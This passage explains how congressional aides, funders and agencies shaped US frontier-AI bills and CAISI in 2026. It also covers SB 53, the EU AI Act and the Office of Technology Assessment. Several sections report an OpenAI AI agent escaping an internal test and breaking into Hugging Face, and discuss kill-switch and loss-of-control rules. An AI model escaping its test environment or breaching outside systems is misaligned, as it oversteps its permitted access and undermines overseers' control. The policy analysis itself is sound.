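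A tester can make its findings harder to present as an endorsement by wording them carefully. "We found no way around the safeguards in 200 hours, and did not test biological risks" is much harder to misuse in this way than "the safeguards are strong". Before starting, the tester should also agree with the company on who may quote the report and whether the government can publicly correct a misleading summary.

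## Staff who advise legislators

CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees, and changing that would take an act of Congress. Members seldom write such laws themselves. Their staff decide most of what a bill will cover and negotiate the text with other offices. Bills carry only members' names, so outsiders can usually see how a text changed without learning who changed it.

### How staff shape a bill

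An aide usually starts by writing a page or two on what a bill should do, and lawyers in Congress's Offices of the Legislative Counsel turn that into legal text. The lawyers rely on the aide to know which AI systems and events the law should cover.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so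 the bill might not have applied to it. An aide could close the gap by rewriting the bill to exempt only incidents that stay within the developer's test environment.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House the same day, does better on this point. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, with no exception for tests. But it lets the regulator raise the compute threshold and not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The July text also has a clerical error, because it defines its terms in numbered paragraphs but refers to them by letter. A reader looking for the definition of a frontier model in "subsection (l)" won't find it. A careful aide would catch this before a company's lawyers did, though a court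 would probably work out what Congress meant.

Companies also propose wording for bills. In October, Anthropic brought lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a dangerous model. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the commerce secretary could act first, and the developer could then ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). An aide who compared only the dangers listed in the two drafts could easily miss this difference, which determines whether the model keeps running during the legal dispute.

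#### Negotiating with other offices

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split it up instead. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, and the safety rules went separately to Energy and Commerce.

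The sponsors had the most trouble with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Their June draft would, for three years, have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) records objections from consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

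The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft in response to comments. The July bill overrode only new state duties on catastrophic risk, in areas such as audits and incident reports. The June draft required developers with annual revenue above $500m to publish safety plans. The July bill instead required them from any developer that had earned more than $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI over three years, which would have added companies with huge spending but few customers.

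In November Trahan revised the preemption clause again to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. This concession made the bill acceptable to more Democrats, but it may have driven away the bill's main Republican sponsor, Obernolte, who has not put his name to the new version.

#### Witnesses and questions

Committee staff choose most of the witnesses at a hearing, and so decide much of what members hear about. In autumn 2026 a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Three of the five witnesses thezvi lists work mainly on severe risks from AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. A panel of hospital and bank executives would have given the senators a different picture of what agents do.

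One observer of the hearing was surprised that most of the senators understood terms such as "misalignment" and "recursive self-improvement", and that all of them knew details of the Hugging Face breach. That suggests their aides had briefed them well, though the observer already agreed with much of what the witnesses said.

Members usually get only a few minutes each to question witnesses, so an aide tries to write questions that can't be answered with generalities. "How many days did you have to test your last model, and what did you run out of time to check?" should produce a fact that somebody can put into a bill, whereas "Is your testing rigorous?" lets the witness give a speech. After the hearing, staff can send further questions for written answers, which helps when a witness has promised to look something up.

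### What personal and committee staff can change

| Stage | Personal staff | Committee staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | Prepare their member's own bills and amendments | Prepare the text that the chair asks the committee to amend |
| Hearings | Suggest witnesses and write their member's questions | Plan the hearing and choose the witnesses, with the majority choosing most |
| Committee vote | Recruit supporters and recommend how to vote | Advise the chair whether and when to hold a vote |
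| Overseeing agencies and companies | Draft letters that the recipient can ignore | Draft document requests and, if the chair agrees, subpoenas |
| Later negotiations | Look after their member's provisions | Settle much of the final wording with the other chamber |

A good bill from a personal office can therefore wait indefinitely. Obernolte has a master's degree and entered AI contests as a teenager, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). But he still needed Energy and Commerce to schedule a hearing on FRONTIER, and in September he could only say he hoped for one in November. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz postponed a planned vote on AI bills in July because senators couldn't agree on a package, according to the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

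Personal staff have more freedom when first proposing an idea. They need only one member willing to introduce it, whereas committee staff have to consider what a majority of their committee will accept.

### How AI becomes a party issue

A bill can lose support from one party because of how an aide words it or whom the committee invites to speak. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this in state legislatures for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed AI bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

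Of the legislators who responded, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between parties. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building up government expertise in AI, so even a proposal to hire more advisers can divide a committee.

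An Idaho Republican introduced a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. He first wanted to require proof that the software was free from bias, but he dropped that requirement after other legislators disputed that racial bias was a problem. He kept a rule that the public must be able to inspect how the software works, and the bill passed unanimously. One of its strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business if courts replaced bail with software. An aide hearing the coalition praise transparency would want to know about that financial interest.

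In 2021, Colorado's legislature considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations opposed it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, which won some Republican votes even though it was stricter in some ways than the insurance bill. This fits the survey, in which Democrats and Republicans were about equally willing to listen to academics on specific AI questions. But the bills also differed in subject and in which companies they affected, so the witnesses may not explain the votes.

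The survey had a response rate of about 2% and predates ChatGPT, and the case studies leave out every bill that failed. Jacobson and colleagues think agreement has become harder since then, partly because legislators have moved from mild measures to stronger ones. They also warn that early agreement can be shallow. An Illinois Democrat objected that merely telling job applicants about AI might help employers justify using it without preventing discrimination. An aide who removes everything controversial from a bill may help it pass but leave it with very little effect.

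### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give both parties technical advice. The office produced about 750 reports in its 23 years. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the next year, as part of Speaker Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Some of them also thought OTA was slow, duplicated other agencies' work and leaned towards the Democrats. By then it cost $22m a year, or about $45m in today's money. It produced an average of 33 reports a year, so each cost about $670,000 at the prices of the time, though the reports varied greatly in length.

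In 2019, GAO, Congress's audit office, set up a science and technology team to take over some of this work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Supporters of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) argue that legislators need someone who can tell them what lobbyists leave out. Four AI companies (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) spent $48.5m on lobbying in a year, slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's money. Fellowships supply some experts, but most fellows leave after a year or so, and critics complain that some programmes have links to the industry. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

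Opponents can reply that Congress should expand the GAO team instead of paying for a second bureaucracy. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who once co-wrote a paper with Kosar in favour of a revival, now thinks an equivalent office would cost closer to $100m a year. He also thinks it would have to change, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. Voters often believe Congress already has too many staff, so members would find the expense hard to defend.

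Speed may be the most serious difficulty. OTA's major studies often took more than a year, and at the recent pace of AI progress, the models they described would be several generations old by publication. A revived office would need to answer questions within days and keep its long studies for subjects that change slowly, such as who should be liable for an agent's mistakes.

Germany's parliament has had a similar office since 1990, run by researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. About six months after ChatGPT's release, the office published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI. This shows that a permanent office can work fairly fast, though not that the study changed any law. The main AI rules that apply in Germany came from the European Union.

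Putting more money into committee staff, who already know the bills, is a cheaper way to get some of the same benefit. But they work for one party's leaders, and many lose their jobs when control of Congress changes. OTA's staff served both parties, so Congress could keep their knowledge after an election.

### From the California report to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report did not endorse any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report to expand his bill SB 53.

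| What the group recommended | What SB 53 requires | What SB 53 leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish more about safety, testing and training data | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Any duty to say where training data came from |
| Report harmful events to the government | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Loss of control that injures nobody, unless it meets another part of the definition |
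| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation against covered employees, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Contractors, and employees whose work doesn't involve assessing or managing these risks |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect independent researchers | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators | Compulsory evaluation, and legal protection for the researchers |
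| Use thresholds that officials can update | A compute threshold and a revenue test, with yearly advice from a state agency on changing the definitions | Power for the agency to change them itself |

Not everything in the middle column came from the report. Wiener had put whistleblower protections into his bill by the end of February 2025, about three weeks before the group published its draft. He added the publication and incident-reporting duties in July, about three weeks after the final report, so it is more plausible that the group influenced those. The July version also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

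Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which partly makes up for the first omission. The gap on loss of control looks more serious after the Hugging Face breach, which probably would not have counted under that heading in SB 53 because it injured nobody.

The report also helped politically. Newsom had rejected a bill from the same senator a year earlier. When he signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office could present it as a response to experts he had chosen. But SB 53 was also milder than the earlier bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, so he might have signed it without the report.

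SB 53's wording has since spread beyond California. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and much of the same language. So does Anthropic's draft bill, which mirrors California law, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Whoever chose the 50-person threshold in Sacramento therefore influenced a federal debate they may have had no other part in.

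*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up AI committees and 18 of these had published reports. The reports generally discussed AI's benefits more than its risks, and often covered the risks only briefly.

### The European Parliament's negotiators

European Parliament staff can play an even more direct part in writing laws. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament voted to add some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the omission obvious. It then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents national governments.

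Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache led the Parliament's side. Their advisers, Laura Caroli and Dan Nechita, negotiated much of the detail with officials from the Council and the Commission. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German conservative Axel Voss, was also closely involved. The negotiators worked from a table with a column for each institution's text and a fourth for the compromise. They filled in whatever they could agree on and left the hardest disputes to the politicians.

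One of those disputes was over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. Parliament's negotiators insisted on legal duties but accepted a two-tier system, with most of the duties falling on companies whose models pose systemic risks. The politicians settled the dispute that December after three days of talks. Companies can still use codes to show that they comply with the law.

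The advisers deserve only part of the credit for the result. They worked from a position the Parliament had voted for, and the other institutions also proposed tiers. But by the time ministers and members met, their staff had narrowed the choices.

### The policy window of 2026

The July breach increased pressure on Congress to act on AI, and it grew in September when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Within days, several leading AI executives called for slower development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

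Lawmakers suddenly wanted briefings. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, had arranged to meet one representative that month, but about six came and asked him questions like "How much time do we have?" An aide who could calmly answer such questions and explain the main disagreements among experts would have been very useful that week.

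Congress passed nothing before the elections. The House had one week left before its break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The attention was more useful to people who had already done the work. Obernolte and Trahan were able to introduce FRONTIER two days after OpenAI's disclosure because they had been revising its text since June. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on the same day. If they wrote it in response to the breach, haste might explain why its definitions don't seem to cover the breach.

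In November Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will set the agenda in both chambers from January 2027, but they can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than Democrats have. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Aides therefore have a reason to look for Republican sponsors and to avoid wording that would drive them away.

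### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December members had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

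| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Stage | Revision of the July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
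| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
| New work for advisers and testers | Running the regulator, licensing and advising on evaluators | Deciding whether to approve models | Testing models before companies use or release them |

FRONTIER's July text is the most specific about jobs. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, and expert panels to advise on which evaluators to license. The June draft relied on a director of CAISI instead, according to an earlier summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Independent organisations would also need to hire evaluators under FRONTIER and MONITOR. These evaluators would work outside government, but their findings could determine what the government does.

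The SAFE AI bill goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require people to keep meaningful control of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for some unintended harms their models cause to other people. To decide how fast a company may improve its models, CAISI officials would need much better measurements than anyone has now.

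Most of SAFE AI's measures would not start until 18 months after the bill was signed, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Even if the president signed the bill on 3 January 2027, the day the new Congress begins, most of it would not apply until July 2028, when models may be far more capable.

CAISI would need the delay to write standards, find evaluators and get them security clearances where necessary. FRONTIER's July text gives the regulator only 180 days to issue its main rules, which looks optimistic, since the Commerce Department needed more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule under President Biden's order. But some duties in SAFE AI need less preparation than others. Companies could start reporting incidents within a few months, while embedding evaluators would take longer. An aide could suggest separate start dates,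 which would bring in some information early without requiring tests that nobody is ready to run.

The sponsors of SAFE AI are still open to suggestions. When they released an outline of the bill on 19 November, Beyer said they were seeking input from experts and working with the relevant committees (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A researcher who sends them a workable definition now is more likely to change the bill than one who testifies after a committee has settled its text.

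Senator Maria Cantwell's plans may matter as much as any of the three bills. She chaired the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025 and could chair it again. In October she proposed federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. Her staff could take parts from several bills.

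### Hiring for January 2027

Offices will be hiring for the new Congress, but it isn't clear how many of the jobs will be for AI specialists, because there is no central count and offices fill many posts through personal contacts. Most of the turnover will be on committees. In the House, the majority normally gets about two-thirds of a committee's staff budget. On a committee with 60 staff, a switch from Republican to Democratic control would take Democrats from about 20 staff to 40 and Republicans from about 40 to 20.

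Some of the new Democratic staff will probably work on AI, because incoming committee leaders have promised investigations of AI companies, chip exports and the government's use of AI. The investigations need people who can read a technical document and notice what is missing, so the work may suit former testers as well as lawyers.

Congress may not create a new AI committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one because it would take subjects away from their committees. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had not agreed by 4 December on whether to create one in the Senate either. House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help Congress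 respond quickly to AI incidents. House caucuses don't have their own staff budgets, so members' personal aides will do most of the work.

Republican offices will have fewer committee jobs, but they may also have fewer qualified applicants. Samuel Hammond told Transformer that Congress lacks technical talent in general and "especially on the right". Senate Democrats are four votes short of 60, so an AI expert in a Republican senator's office could improve a bill's chances more than an additional expert on a Democratic committee's staff.

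## Funders, former employers and political superiors

Congressional offices that lack an AI expert often bring in one whose salary is paid by an outside funder. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

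Some of the fellows worked close to the main decisions. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI for the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. This was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

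### The charge against Horizon

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit its backers. Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, and his foundation had given OpenAI $30m in 2017. One of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Critics feared that licences would protect those two companies from smaller rivals.

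Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and a spokesman for his foundation argued that rules for frontier models would cost the richest companies most.

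An Open Philanthropy page from August 2022 weakens Horizon's answer, at least for its first class. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. However, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which weakens the charge that licences were meant as a favour to Anthropic.

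Politico found fellows who were well placed to influence AI bills, but it did not identify a clause that any of them had written to suit Open Philanthropy. Stretton's objection doesn't depend on such a clause. Conflict-of-interest rules cover people who might be biased, because outsiders can rarely prove actual bias.

A funder can also influence policy without instructing anyone, by paying for people who already share its concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would spend its limited attention on future catastrophes and neglect biased software, misinformation and privacy. Zwetsloot said government offices should ideally have their own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. The catastrophic risks look less speculative after the events of 2026 than they did in 2023, but Raji's concern about how Congress divides its attention still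 applies. An office whose only AI expert specialises in biological weapons will probably hear too little about hiring software.

By late 2025 critics were complaining about a different policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on export controls, which many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow had worked on the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Republican Senator Jim Banks had a fellow in his office and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks was a critic of China anyway, so he might have introduced it without the fellow's influence.

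The same article counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that the foundation's first grant to Horizon was $2.9m. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, added $11.8m in 2023. Horizon says it now has many donors across the political spectrum. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

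Much of the advice about AI policy careers has the same funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its primary funder, and did so in an article that mentioned one of the foundation's directors. Coefficient Giving is also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, according to The Stanford Review, a student publication. The shared funding doesn't make their guides wrong, but it does make agreement between them weaker evidence that the advice is right.

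### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND received $5.5m from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10m in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another policy network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

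That October, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had helped inform new export controls and an important executive action he expected the White House to take the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October.

This is better evidence of influence than anything published about Horizon, since it comes from RAND's own staff, but it is weaker evidence of improper influence. Agencies pay RAND to inform them, and a RAND spokesman said its rules prevent funders from affecting its conclusions. The order required developers to report on large training runs but contained no licensing scheme like the one in Alstott's plan, so it did little to shut out small competitors, if that was the aim.

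The secrecy is harder to defend. RAND said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, but 40 congressional aides could already read it while people who disagreed with it could not. That September, Matheny had also joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. RAND said he had no financial interest in the company, and he left the trust in December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

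### An accusation built mostly on acquaintances

In October 2026 The Stanford Review accused effective altruists of planning a campaign to turn OpenAI's July security breach into public support for slowing AI development.

Its best evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo both shared the post within 15 minutes. Some people almost certainly knew about the announcement in advance. But people who resign in protest often arrange publicity, and these details don't show that anyone planned the events of the previous two months.

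Most of the remaining evidence is about who knew whom. The article lists old accounts on an effective altruism forum, past employers, donations, marriages and former housemates. It notes that two AI bills appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and that Anthropic ranks first or second among contributors to two of the sponsors, Representatives Obernolte and Lieu. But Obernolte had been revising his bill since June. Companies can't legally donate directly to federal candidates, so totals listed under a company's name normally come from its employees and political action committee.

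The article would need messages, a plan or a grant with conditions to support a charge of orchestration. Politico had evidence closer to that in Alstott's email. The ties are still useful for an aide to know. Redwood Research, which worked with METR to investigate the breach, shares two funders with Encode AI, which helped organise an open letter calling for a slowdown. An aide who relies on the investigation could ask an engineer with different funders to check the technical findings in the 91-page report.

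### Company money and advisers' investments

Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $48.5m on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, almost five times what Congress gives CAISI each year. The money mainly buys time and expertise. The day after a bill appears, a company can send a specialist to explain a clause to a congressional aide who may have three other bills to read.

An aide can reduce the bias by asking a rival company to respond to the first company's argument. This works well on chip exports, because Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic has argued for tighter controls. When the companies agree, for instance on keeping their methods secret, the aide needs to ask a university researcher or a government tester instead.

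Some advisers hold investments that their advice could affect. Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in matters that would directly affect their finances, but the person who appointed them can waive the ban if the interest seems too small to affect their work. David Sacks received two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, while he was President Trump's AI and crypto czar. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200m of related holdings, at least $85m of which was his.

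That November, the New York Times reported that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in AI-related companies that his policies could help. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. The number of companies doesn't show how much he stood to gain, and public filings give values only in broad ranges. Outsiders therefore had to trust the White House's judgement that his remaining interests were small.

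According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, Sacks argued in July 2026 that restrictions on Chinese models would mainly serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheap open models help many venture-backed startups, so his listeners should know what he owns. His argument could still be right, because a ban would remove some of the two companies' cheapest competitors.

By then Sacks was advising from outside the White House staff, but he still had an ally there. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person "carrying the torch" for Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. A waiver or recusal covers only one person, not colleagues who share that person's views and have no investments to declare.

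#### Returning to industry

People also leave government for the companies they used to oversee. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. So did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the 2022 chip controls at the National Security Council. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, and the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for them until two years after he left office.

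American law permanently forbids former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled personally. The most senior must also wait a year or more before lobbying their old department. But they can join a company at once and tell it privately how their former colleagues think. An official who hopes for such a job may treat the company leniently while still in government, and rules about later lobbying don't prevent that.

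Governments would find it hard to avoid hiring from industry altogether. Jade Leung came to the British government from OpenAI, and while she was chief technology officer of UK AISI, it found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models. This is only one case, but it is some evidence that a former employee can help run an office that reports unwelcome findings about the company.

### Burns, Fall and control of CAISI

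In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but dropped him within days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites unnamed sources who said the department had picked someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the replacement, Chris Fall, but did not say what was wrong with Burns. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.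 None of these accounts mentions a complaint about his work, which he had barely started, so the Post's explanation is plausible, though the department has not confirmed it.

Recusal would have been a milder solution. Under ethics rules, new officials normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year if their impartiality would be in doubt, so a deputy could have supervised the tests of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic is one of only five leading American developers, so Burns would have missed a large part of the job, and Anthropic's rivals might have doubted that he was really recusing himself.

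The example may also put other people off. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, and a researcher who leaves a company for a government post usually gives up a much higher salary. Fewer people will take that risk if the job can disappear within a week because the president's staff dislike their former employer.

Fall left in July after three months, and Collins reported no reason. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why. Khanna (2026) wrote in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House "abruptly ousted" both directors. Only the resignation is well established. The Commerce Department had suggested that it could name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still running CAISI as well.

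#### The halt in publication

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out its new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order created a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to attack a network could help someone else do it.

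The halt was partial. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Readers would get a distorted comparison if officials regularly released findings about Chinese models and held back those about American ones. One report is too little to establish such a pattern, and CAISI published less than before even on Chinese models. Khanna complained that it had stopped reporting on these models' propaganda and censorship, although Trump's own AI Action Plan had called for it to publish such work "as appropriate".

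Members of both parties objected to the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued that its reports helped American researchers and warned businesses about insecure Chinese models. Those arguments probably had a better chance of persuading this administration than a complaint about independence.

#### The case for being close to the White House

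Some people think CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The two former officials who described the arrangement asked for anonymity to protect people still working there.

Some evidence supports this view. CAISI's independence did it little good in June, when its tests apparently had hardly any influence on officials' decision to restrict Anthropic's models. In Britain, Leung advised the prime minister while helping to run the testing body, which has much more influence than CAISI. The White House can also help CAISI by asking Congress for a larger budget.

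But Leung held a public post with a title, while CAISI's reported arrangement is informal. If a finding changes between CAISI and the White House, outsiders may not know who changed it. A written reporting line would give CAISI the same access, and its terms could require that findings go to the White House and the commerce secretary at the same time, and bar the White House from editing them.

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. The House bill that would give CAISI a basis in law calls for a study of moving it out of its parent institute. Moving to another department wouldn't protect the director from the White House, since the president appoints every department's head.

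### Schedule Policy/Career

Career officials have traditionally been harder to dismiss than appointees like Burns and Fall, and could usually appeal a dismissal to an independent board. Schedule Policy/Career, a new employment category, takes that right away from some officials whose work influences policy.

Trump first tried to strip job protections from some career federal employees in 2020, and he revived the plan on the day he returned to office. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reported that it would cover about 50,000 people. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule in February 2026, although about 94% of the comments it received opposed the change. On 3 June Trump signed an order that reclassified the first group of employees.

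Schedule Policy/Career covers fewer employees than many expected. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts about 8,000, in more than 4,800 positions. According to OPM, 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Commerce, which contains CAISI and the office that controls chip exports, is one of the five departments with the most positions on the list.

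The Office of Management and Budget listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518. It also accounts for most of the people below GS-15, and even junior staff there can influence large decisions on AI. Someone who thinks a testing programme needs more money must now say so to superiors who can fire them at will.

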